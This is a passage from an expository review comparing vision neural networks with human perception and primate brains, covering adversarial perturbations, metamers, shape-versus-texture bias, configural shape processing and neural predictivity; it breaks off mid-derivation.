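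The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Even with a maximum change of 2, the 389 participants chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation. Two more experiments with other pairs of pictures gave similar results.

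A simple model shows why such a small effect is detectable. Suppose the evidence for "cat" in picture $i$ is

$$E_i=w_s s_i+w_f f_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the evidence from the clearly visible object, $f_i$ is the evidence from the faint pattern, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ measure how much each affects the observer. Both pictures show the same omelette, so $s_1=s_2$, and

$$E_1-E_2=w_f(f_1-f_2).$$

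The visible object cancels out of this comparison. If $w_f is slightly above zero, people will choose correctly more than half the time, and the researchers will detect this with enough answers. An average of 52% is three standard errors above chance after about 5,600 independent answers. In everyday recognition the visible object does not cancel out, so the faint pattern's influence depends on the ratio of $w_f$ to $w_s$. Above-chance choices therefore show that people are sensitive to the faint pattern, but not that they rely on it to recognise a cat.

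The result still rules out the explanation that these perturbations exploit only accidents in one network's weights, because people should not have responded to such perturbations. It also qualifies the idea that the features behind adversarial examples are invisible to people. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. However, they computed the perturbations using several networks together. This favours patterns that different networks share and tends to exclude perturbations that fool only one network, like those Nakkiran made.

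People also chose perturbations from a transformer-like network more often than those from a convolutional one when asked which resembled the target. The transformer-like network's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges. The correlation between edge strength and preference was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the preference on individual pictures.

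### Perturbations that people can see

The effect is much larger when the perturbations come from adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

At the largest perturbation size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 did not move people towards the target, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

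These perturbations are not tiny. Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$, to 30. An image in their experiment consists of 150,528 numbers. If those numbers range from 0 to 1 and all change by the same amount, each changes by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.077,$$

or about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. That is more than the largest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments with pairs of pictures, which was 16. But random changes of this overall size hardly affect what people recognise, so the effect depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as its size.

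Adversarially trained networks and people must therefore share some features, because image changes generated using a network could not lead people to a chosen animal 60% of the time if they altered only properties that people ignore. But the match is incomplete, since perturbations had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second adversarially trained network.

The result also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. If a perturbation makes a picture of a dog look like a cat to people as well as to the network, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. A test that still scores only "dog" as correct will make the network seem less similar to people than it is.

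### Robust accuracy and its limits

*Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly after an attacker has perturbed them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set a record of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with a network that scored 93.68% on unaltered pictures. The attack, AutoAttack, could change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

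They also asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the loss. For pictures as good as real ones, it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the loss $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ computing operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then in use.

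To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 perturbed pictures that their best network got wrong, and were right on about 64%. If people classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures *invalid*, meaning that the perturbed picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. They counted a picture as valid if one person gave the correct label with high confidence, or if at least two of four raters, one of which was GPT-4, did so at any confidence level. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most people made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the estimate for people was 96.5%.

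Removing unfair test pictures leaves a gap of 17 points. Even the most robust network of 2024 often failed on pictures in which people could still see the right object. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three researchers who knew the study's purpose, and it assumes perfect accuracy on most of the pictures. It also depends on the network used for the attack. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from ordinary networks hardly affect people, so human accuracy would probably have been higher on pictures made to fool a less robust network. The close match between the human score and the predicted limit of 90% may therefore be partly a coincidence.

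### Making a model metamer

Adversarial tests look for changes that affect a network too much, whereas metamers reveal changes that it ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. Show a natural image $x$ to a network and record the activations $h_k(x)$ of layer $k$.
2. Start with an image $x'$ of random noise.
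3. Keep the weights fixed and repeatedly adjust the pixels of $x'$ to reduce the difference in activations,
$$\frac{\|h_k(x')-h_k(x)\|_2}{\|h_k(x)\|_2}.$$
4. Accept the result only if its activations match those of $x$ much better than the activations of two randomly chosen natural images match each other, and the network gives both images the same label.
5. Ask people to classify the accepted image.

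Each layer uses only the output of earlier layers, so if two images produce the same activations in layer $k$, all later layers and the final answer will also match. Earlier layers may still respond differently. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise all of its metamers.

Passing this test does not show that a network sees the way people do. A layer that stored every pixel would pass, because its metamers would be copies of the original photographs. Early layers do well largely for this reason. Later layers are more informative because they discard much more of the image.

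### Metamers in vision and hearing

In Feather and colleagues' vision experiments, people sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early layers, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance by the final layers. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, although the network classified them as reliably as the original photographs.

The researchers found the same pattern in two networks trained to recognise speech. People heard two-second clips and chose the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. They recognised far fewer words in metamers from late layers, and many of these metamers sounded like noise.

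Feather and colleagues then tried several changes to the networks and to the search:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of late-layer visual metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on larger collections of pictures | Recognition still fell sharply in late layers |
| Training without category labels | Still near chance in the final layers |
| Training on pictures with altered textures | No improvement |
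| Training on random perturbations | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but still well below natural pictures |
| Searching for smoother images | Some improvement, but less than adversarial training |

Adversarial training also made the speech networks' metamers easier to understand. It helped more when the researchers perturbed a simulated response of the inner ear than when they perturbed the sound itself.

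Greater robustness does not seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. A network can therefore resist small perturbations and still ignore changes that people notice, as in the star-and-moon example.

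Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too. How well they did was a good predictor of how well people did, which implies that many of the unrecognisable metamers depend on peculiarities of a single network. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has learned to be insensitive to some changes that both people and other networks are sensitive to.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the view that networks are converging. Networks can agree on which photographs are similar and still differ greatly in which other images they treat as equivalent. The result also limits the explanation that networks rely on real features that people cannot see. If a network's late layers responded only to faint patterns that reliably indicate a dog, other networks that had learned the same patterns should recognise its dog metamers.

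A network might use human features on ordinary pictures and still treat strange metamers like those pictures, because training on photographs does little to make it respond sensibly to images unlike any photograph. But a layer in such a network would respond to noise as if the human features were there, so its activations alone could not establish that a picture contained an ear or a tail.

### How the choice of metamer affects the result

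Many different images can match the same activations, and the search finds only some of them. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that changing the loss function used to generate these images can lead to very different conclusions. It also finds that some training choices help networks learn to ignore the same image changes as people.

Feather and colleagues found that people still recognised metamers poorly with several search procedures, although favouring smooth images improved recognition. This steers the search towards images that look more like photographs, so it can miss strange metamers that also match the network's activations. An unrecognisable metamer is strong evidence of a mismatch between people and the network if its activations closely match those of the original image. A recognisable metamer is weaker evidence of agreement,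 because the same layer may have many unrecognisable metamers that the search did not find.

In the opposite search, researchers would look for images that people treat as equivalent and check whether a network does too. They cannot read the activations of a person's visual system in as much detail as a network's, so they must rely on what people report. *MAME* presents a method that uses this feedback to guide the search for metamers.

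### Images that make networks disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used people's answers to decide between networks. Accurate networks nearly always give the same answers on ordinary test pictures, so human answers to those pictures cannot show which network is more like a person. They therefore generated *controversial stimuli*, images that two networks confidently classify in different ways. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, a person's answer can match at most one of them.

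For networks $A$ and $B$ and digits $a$ and $b$, the researchers scored an image $x$ by

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\}.$$

Here $p_A(a\mid x)$ is the probability that network $A$ gives to digit $a$ being in the image. Suppose $A$ gives probabilities of 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while $B$ gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.20 to 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. Because the score is the smallest term, it is high only when $A$ gives a high probability to one digit and a low probability to the other, and $B$ does the reverse. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and kept images that scored at least 0.75.

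They compared nine models trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. Participants could rate several digits as likely, or none, whereas those in Zhou and Firestone's experiments had to choose an answer even if none fit well.

When both models were discriminative, trained only to separate the digits, the controversial images were mostly meaningless to people, which counts against both models. When a discriminative model was paired with a generative one, which learns what examples of each digit look like, people usually saw the generative model's digit. An adversarially trained discriminative model produced traces of recognisable digits, in line with the results for perturbations and metamers.

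A generative model called Analysis by Synthesis best predicted people's ratings. It has a separate network for each digit and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. Using separate networks did not explain its success, because ten separate discriminative networks did not match people any better than one. In a second experiment, with CIFAR-10 pictures, the best model combined discriminative and generative training. No model in either experiment fully explained people's answers.

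These results support Geirhos and colleagues' claim that discriminative training partly causes shortcuts. But the digits and CIFAR-10 pictures in Golan and colleagues' experiments are tiny and belong to only ten categories, so the experiments don't show whether generative training would have the same advantage with full-size photographs.

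## Do networks recognise objects by shape, texture or the arrangement of parts?

A *cue-conflict image* contains two features that point to different answers, whereas controversial stimuli make two networks disagree. If a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin, an observer who answers "cat" is relying on shape, and one who answers "elephant" is relying on texture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such images with *style transfer*, which adjusts a picture until its activations in a trained network resemble those for one photograph (the cat) and the correlations between its activations resemble those for another (the skin). They used 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each cue-conflict image for a fraction of a second and clicked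 on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that fit either the shape or the texture:

$$B=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Answers that fit neither do not count. Here are invented results for three networks on 100 images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
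|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 45 | 40 | 25% |
| B | 15 | 5 | 80 | 75% |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |

In the real experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

People also recognised the plain texture photographs almost perfectly, so elephant skin is not one of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, and the result fits the shortcut view better. BagNets classify pictures using only small patches. Even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, one of them had the right category among its five guesses for 70% of ImageNet's test pictures.

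### How training sets the bias

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) examined whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many small S's. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

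The preference for texture seems to come mainly from training on ImageNet. Developers usually train on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Geirhos and colleagues raised shape bias to 81% by training on pictures given the textures of paintings.

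Networks should change with their training data under both the shortcut view and the optimistic view, so these results do not favour either, but they are evidence against the idea that a convolutional network has to rely on texture. Hermann and colleagues also extracted more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected, so a network can represent a shape and still base its decision on something else.

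Later networks have a weaker preference for texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found this in vision transformers, and others that found vision-language models use shape in a way closer to how people do. The cause may be *attention*, which lets a transformer combine information from distant patches of an image, but Hermann and colleagues found that replacing convolution with attention made little difference to shape bias, which suggests that training matters more.

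### What the ratio hides

Networks B and C in the invented example have the same shape bias, although C recognised four times as many shapes as B. B recognised no more shapes than A, and its bias is three times as high only because it recognised fewer textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers can mistake a drop in texture recognition for better use of shape.

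Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 partly on pictures reduced to edges, and its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because it gave fewer texture answers. Texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9% of all images, while shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%. If the texture answers had stayed the same, the bias would have been 20.9%. Their best combination of changes increased shape answers more, to 38.3%.

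Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures. Agreement between people, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. Someone who can't recognise a texture may answer by shape for that reason alone, so the human score of 95.9% probably overstates people's preference for shape.

A network's measured shape bias also depends on which answers it can give. Researchers usually restrict the answers to a small set of categories. Under this restriction, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in an average of 20% of the images and the texture in 30%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. When the networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of 16%. Kim and colleagues prefer the full set of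 labels because it reflects what a network would normally answer. But people in these experiments also choose from a short list, so the restriction makes the two tasks more alike.

Burgert and colleagues add three objections:

- The "textures" contain colours and pieces of outline, so a texture answer may depend on either.
- Style transfer fills the background with the texture as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the image.
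- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. When the researchers removed the texture from the background but left it inside the object, shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks, by about as much as others had achieved by training on stylised pictures. Part of the original difference between people and networks therefore came from the design of the images.

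### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of putting features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them, weakened texture by smoothing away fine surface detail, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

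| | Large tiles shuffled (3 × 3) | Small tiles shuffled (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small image tiles reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on *local shape*, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel, and have no built-in bias towards texture. With modern training, the same network lost much less accuracy, and CLIP scored close to people in every column.

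These numbers fit the optimistic view quite well, but the basic network still depended on texture more than people did. It lost a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture, while people lost 2%. The test with large tiles reveals little about overall shape. People kept almost all their accuracy on it, presumably because a single tile could contain a recognisable part.

Comparing the columns with one another is also risky, because shuffling small tiles may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of change on a common scale. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how far apart the categories were, relative to the spread within each category:

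$$J=\frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For example, if $J$ falls from 2.0 for clean pictures to 1.2 for blurred ones, the *Semantic Degradation Index* (SDI) is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues then compared blur, which weakens texture, with smooth warping, which disrupts shape, at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure, the networks do rely more on texture than on shape.

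The reversal depends on whether the index measures damage fairly. The index records how blur and warping change a particular set of hand-designed measurements, which may be more sensitive than a network to one of the two distortions. Blur also weakens outlines, so it would impair even a network that used only contours. In a check of one typical setting, blur reduced a measure of how well edges matched the original by 43%.

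Neither suppression study can therefore show whether networks in general rely more on shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues' comparison of a network with people is more reliable because it uses the same altered pictures for both, and so does not need a common scale for different kinds of damage.

### Parts without a whole

A network with a perfect shape bias could still label a picture a bear because of either the animal's overall form or the curve of one paw. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 with pictures that separated these possibilities. When the researchers disrupted an object's overall shape but preserved its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for ordinary shapes. When they changed the local contour instead, people had no difficulty,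 but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly.

This pattern is stronger evidence than a preference in cue-conflict images that networks and people use different features, because each change impaired one but not the other. It also agrees with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion about local shape, although they present that conclusion as a challenge to the usual account of networks.

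In 2022 Baker and Elder used what are now called "Frankenstein" stimuli, made by cutting an animal silhouette in half horizontally, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the pieces. This keeps the parts nearly the same but makes the animal's overall shape wrong. They concluded that deep networks fail to capture how people perceive the configuration of a shape. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping does not change a symmetrical object, and that black silhouettes may hide subtle differences in configuration.

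Their own test uses *visual anagrams*. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network that ignores their arrangement must give both the same label and will get at least one wrong. The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine kinds of animal, so guessing scores $1/9^2$, or about 1.2%.

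The table shows results for 72 pairs. DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer | 75.0% | 77.8% |

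ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the best of the 86 networks came close to people. SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the labelled transformer only 17, although their ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same.

Shape bias did not predict these scores well either. Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64. The Configural Shape Score also better predicted whether a network relied on the object rather than the background, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Networks that use the whole object may therefore be less prone to shortcuts such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, though broader training data could cause both the higher scores and the lower reliance on background.

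Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because the anagrams look like paintings on a grey background, and a network trained on photographs may be bad at recognising paintings. If a network recognised 49% of such pictures, and its successes on the two members of a pair were independent, it would score $0.49^2$, or about 24%, without ever confusing two arrangements of the same pieces. Doshi and colleagues also compared activations for pictures that shared pieces with activations for pictures that shared a category. In ResNet-50, activations were more similar for pictures that shared pieces, even in the last layer. In a high-scoring transformer, shared pieces mattered most in early layers and shared category mattered most in late ones.

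### Inside the networks that use arrangement

To find out how DINOv2 solves anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted its attention in one layer at a time. The score dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could draw only on more distant ones. The transformer trained with labels depended less on distant patches.

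DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, and a piece of an anagram is at least four patches wide, so attention that reaches beyond two patches may still stay within one piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate surroundings, but not that it combines information from the whole animal.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, propose a more detailed mechanism. They separated information about each patch's position from information about its content. In high-scoring networks, the position information keeps its geometric layout into the deeper layers, while the content information changes as each patch's representation incorporates distant context. A patch of grey fur could then represent part of a wolf's back without losing its place in the picture. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes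 the same pattern in DINOv2, which preserves positions as content develops, and reports that both effects are weaker in a transformer trained with labels.

This account partly supports the optimistic view, because networks acquired something like a human ability that nobody designed into them. But higher ImageNet accuracy alone did not produce it. The training method seems to matter a great deal, though Doshi and colleagues' comparison does not separate its effect from that of the amount and variety of training data.

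### Fragmented outlines

People can also recognise an object from scattered pieces of its outline, which requires joining the pieces into longer contours, a process psychologists call *contour integration*. Herzog and Schrimpf (2025) report in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* that, of more than 1,000 networks, most performed barely above chance on fragmented objects. Only networks trained on about five billion pictures began to approach human performance. People did better when the fragments were short lines than when they were marks without a direction. Networks with the same advantage for short lines recognised more objects, and the advantage grew with the size of the training set. Training networks on contour integration also gave them a high shape bias.

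Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks could sort fragmented outlines of objects into 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. People's accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% as the outlines became more complete (guessing would give 8.3%). All the networks were far less accurate than people on the fragmented outlines, although they recognised the original colour photographs perfectly.

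The two reports' findings on how close the largest networks come to people are hard to reconcile. According to both, a network can recognise photographs perfectly with little ability to join fragments. The shortcut view predicts this, because the training task does not require joining fragments. The reported effect of five billion pictures, if it holds up, supports the optimistic view instead.

Part of the gap may come from the procedure, although that doesn't explain the networks' low scores. People saw the most fragmented version of an object first and then more complete ones, so they could have carried over information from earlier views.

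### Do people and networks see textures alike?

Arguments about shape and texture usually assume that texture is the same thing for people and networks. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) tested this with the convolutional network VGG-19 and three transformers, CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT (which learned to generate images). They started from 5,640 photographs of textures, such as braided or woven material, and made three artificial versions of each. The simplest was a pattern of black and white squares, the second was a grey image that kept some of the original's structure, and the third was a colour image that looked much like the original.

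They then checked whether a network organised two versions in the same way. For each texture $i$, they found its nearest neighbour in version $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank $r_i^B$ in version $B$, where a rank of 1 means the nearest. The *information imbalance* is

$$I(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^B,$$

where $N$ is the number of textures. It is close to 0 if the neighbours match and about 1 if they are unrelated. If the nearest neighbour in one version had an average rank of 564 in the other, the result would be $2\times564/5{,}640=0.2$. In CLIP, the photographs and the two more realistic versions matched almost completely, with values of 0.1 or less. VGG-19's values were about 0.9 for every pair of versions.

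Fifty-one people saw three textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. They easily noticed the black-and-white squares but often confused the more realistic versions. Their accuracy in telling two versions apart correlated strongly with the transformers' results but not significantly with VGG-19's. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that transformers may capture human texture perception better than convolutional networks do, and attribute this to the transformers' design.

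The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Four kinds of texture form only six pairs, so each correlation has six points, and three of those involve the black-and-white squares that everyone finds easy to spot. One convolutional network cannot represent all convolutional networks, and CLIP also learned from many more pictures than VGG-19. The tasks differed too. People judged whether two versions looked different, while the network measure was whether both versions put the same textures close together. The three transformers agreed despite having different training objectives, which is somewhat better evidence that networks converge with each other than that they match people.

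### Varying the three cues separately

In a more decisive experiment, researchers would vary the surface texture, local parts and overall arrangement of objects independently. They would first adjust the pictures until people recognised the objects equally well from each cue alone, then count correct answers for each cue instead of reporting only a ratio. To separate the effects of training method and sample size, they would train one network design with labels, with captions and with neither, on small and large samples from the same collection of pictures.

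If the optimistic view is right, the larger samples should bring networks closer to people's use of all three cues under most training methods. If the shortcut view is right, networks should rely on whichever cue was easiest to use in training, and this should change when the researchers make that cue less reliable. If networks stayed accurate after all three cues had become useless to people, and the background didn't reveal the answer, that would be evidence that networks use real features people cannot see. If even the small networks used the cues as people do once the cues were equally recognisable, most of the reported difference would have come from the cue-conflict images.

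## Do internal representations match brains and human similarity judgements?

In the experiments on shape, texture and arrangement, researchers infer which features a network uses from its answers. They can also compare its internal activity with brain recordings from people or animals viewing the same pictures. Many of these recordings come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, where electrodes pick up the activity of single neurons or small groups of them. Researchers also ask people which objects are alike and check whether a network represents the same objects as similar.

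### How researchers measure neural predictivity

*Neural predictivity* is how well a network's activations predict recorded brain responses to the same images. For each neuron, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. Show a set of pictures to the animal and to the network. Record the neuron's response $r(x)$ to each picture $x$ and the activations $a(x)$ of one network layer.
2. Use some of the pictures to find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best convert activations into responses:
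$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_x \big(r(x)-w^\top a(x)-b\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$
The last term keeps the weights small, so that the fit does not simply memorise these pictures.
3. Use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining pictures, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

The network itself stays the same throughout, since the procedure adjusts only $w$ and $b$.

A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), the researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation $\rho$ by the geometric mean of two reliabilities, which measure how consistent the recorded and predicted responses are:

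$$\text{explained variance}=\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{R_{\text{recorded}}\,R_{\text{predicted}}}}\right)^2.$$

With a raw correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.64 and 1, the explained variance is $(0.6/0.8)^2\approx56\%$, instead of 36% without the correction.

Researchers may also leave out the noisiest recordings. For their comparison of 162 models, Mahner and colleagues kept only the recording sites that responded most consistently, which were 157 of 320 in one monkey's IT cortex and 141 of 256 in the other's. Their scores therefore apply to only about half of the sites.

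### Accuracy and the visual cortex

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, trace the idea that better classifiers are better models of the brain to work published by Yamins and colleagues in 2013 and 2014. Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures similarly to IT neurons. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neural responses better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the visual cortex, and that progress in computer vision would also produce better models of the brain.

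For some years, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also better predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex on Brain-Score, the public benchmark that Bowers and colleagues criticise. This held up to an accuracy of about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the variance in IT responses. Among the later networks that exceeded 70%, higher accuracy went with worse predictions.

Brain-Score accepts networks from anonymous contributors, so Linsley and colleagues also tested several hundred networks from a public software library that implements them all in a standard way. They measured accuracy on the multi-label version of ImageNet, for which human scores exist. Of these, 111 fell within the human range and four, all from a family called EVA, exceeded it. But EVA-02, released in 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Linsley and colleagues found a similar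 reversal with newer recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images.

The evidence that the brain match stopped rising with accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it then fell. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the networks that matched the brain best and split the lines at a turning point. If that point is the network with the highest brain-match score, every more accurate network has a lower score by definition, and the second line will tend to slope downwards whatever the networks have learned. The comparison of EVA-02 with MobileNetV3 avoids this problem, but it is only one pair.

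A network can also get a lower score without having lost a feature that matches IT. Brain-Score reduces the activations to fewer dimensions before fitting them to the neurons, and this reduction could remove the feature if other features account for much more of the network's activity.

Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices that might explain why some networks match IT better than others. Among the less accurate networks, the match improved with ImageNet accuracy and with the size of the training set. Among the more accurate ones, the number of weights or layers, the variety of the training data and the type of network all failed to explain which ones matched IT better. They conclude that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. But the more accurate networks differ less from one another in accuracy, which makes any remaining relationship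 between accuracy and the match with IT harder to detect.

Some other results support convergence between networks and the brain. Mahner and colleagues found a strong link between universal dimensions and IT activity, with a correlation of 0.74 across their models, and Chen and Bonner's fMRI results also support convergence. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence as the default and looks for where brains and networks diverge.

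These findings are compatible with a plateau, because a model's performance did not explain how universal its dimensions were. Networks may have learned most of their shared features by the time they reached moderate accuracy, and later gains may have come from something else.

### Early and late responses

Even the networks with the best scores fail to predict much of what IT neurons do. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, found that the top layers of convolutional networks predicted about 50% of the variance at the start of the IT response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. During this later period, IT activity came to indicate the right answer for many difficult pictures. Kar and colleagues infer that the brain needs recurrent processing, in which signals also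 travel back or sideways, to recognise the objects in these pictures. The networks therefore match the brain best before it has resolved the difficult pictures, where people's advantage over networks most needs explaining.

*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares active and passive viewing. Networks predicted IT responses less well when the animals were performing a task than when they were only looking, and the drop was larger late in the response. Yet the responses during the task better predicted accuracy on individual images. A high score from passive viewing may therefore be weak evidence that a network matches the activity that guides a decision.

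### A perfect fit with a different decision rule

Neural predictivity shows that a layer contains information from which one can reconstruct a neuron's response. It does not show that the network uses this information. Let $s$ be $+1$ if an animal has the shape of a cow and $-1$ if it has the shape of a camel, and let $g$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. A network layer has two units,

$$h_1=s+g,\qquad h_2=g,$$

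and the network answers "cow" whenever $h_2$ is positive. It decides entirely by the background. A neuron in a monkey's brain responds to shape alone, so $r=s$. Since

$$r=h_1-h_2,$$
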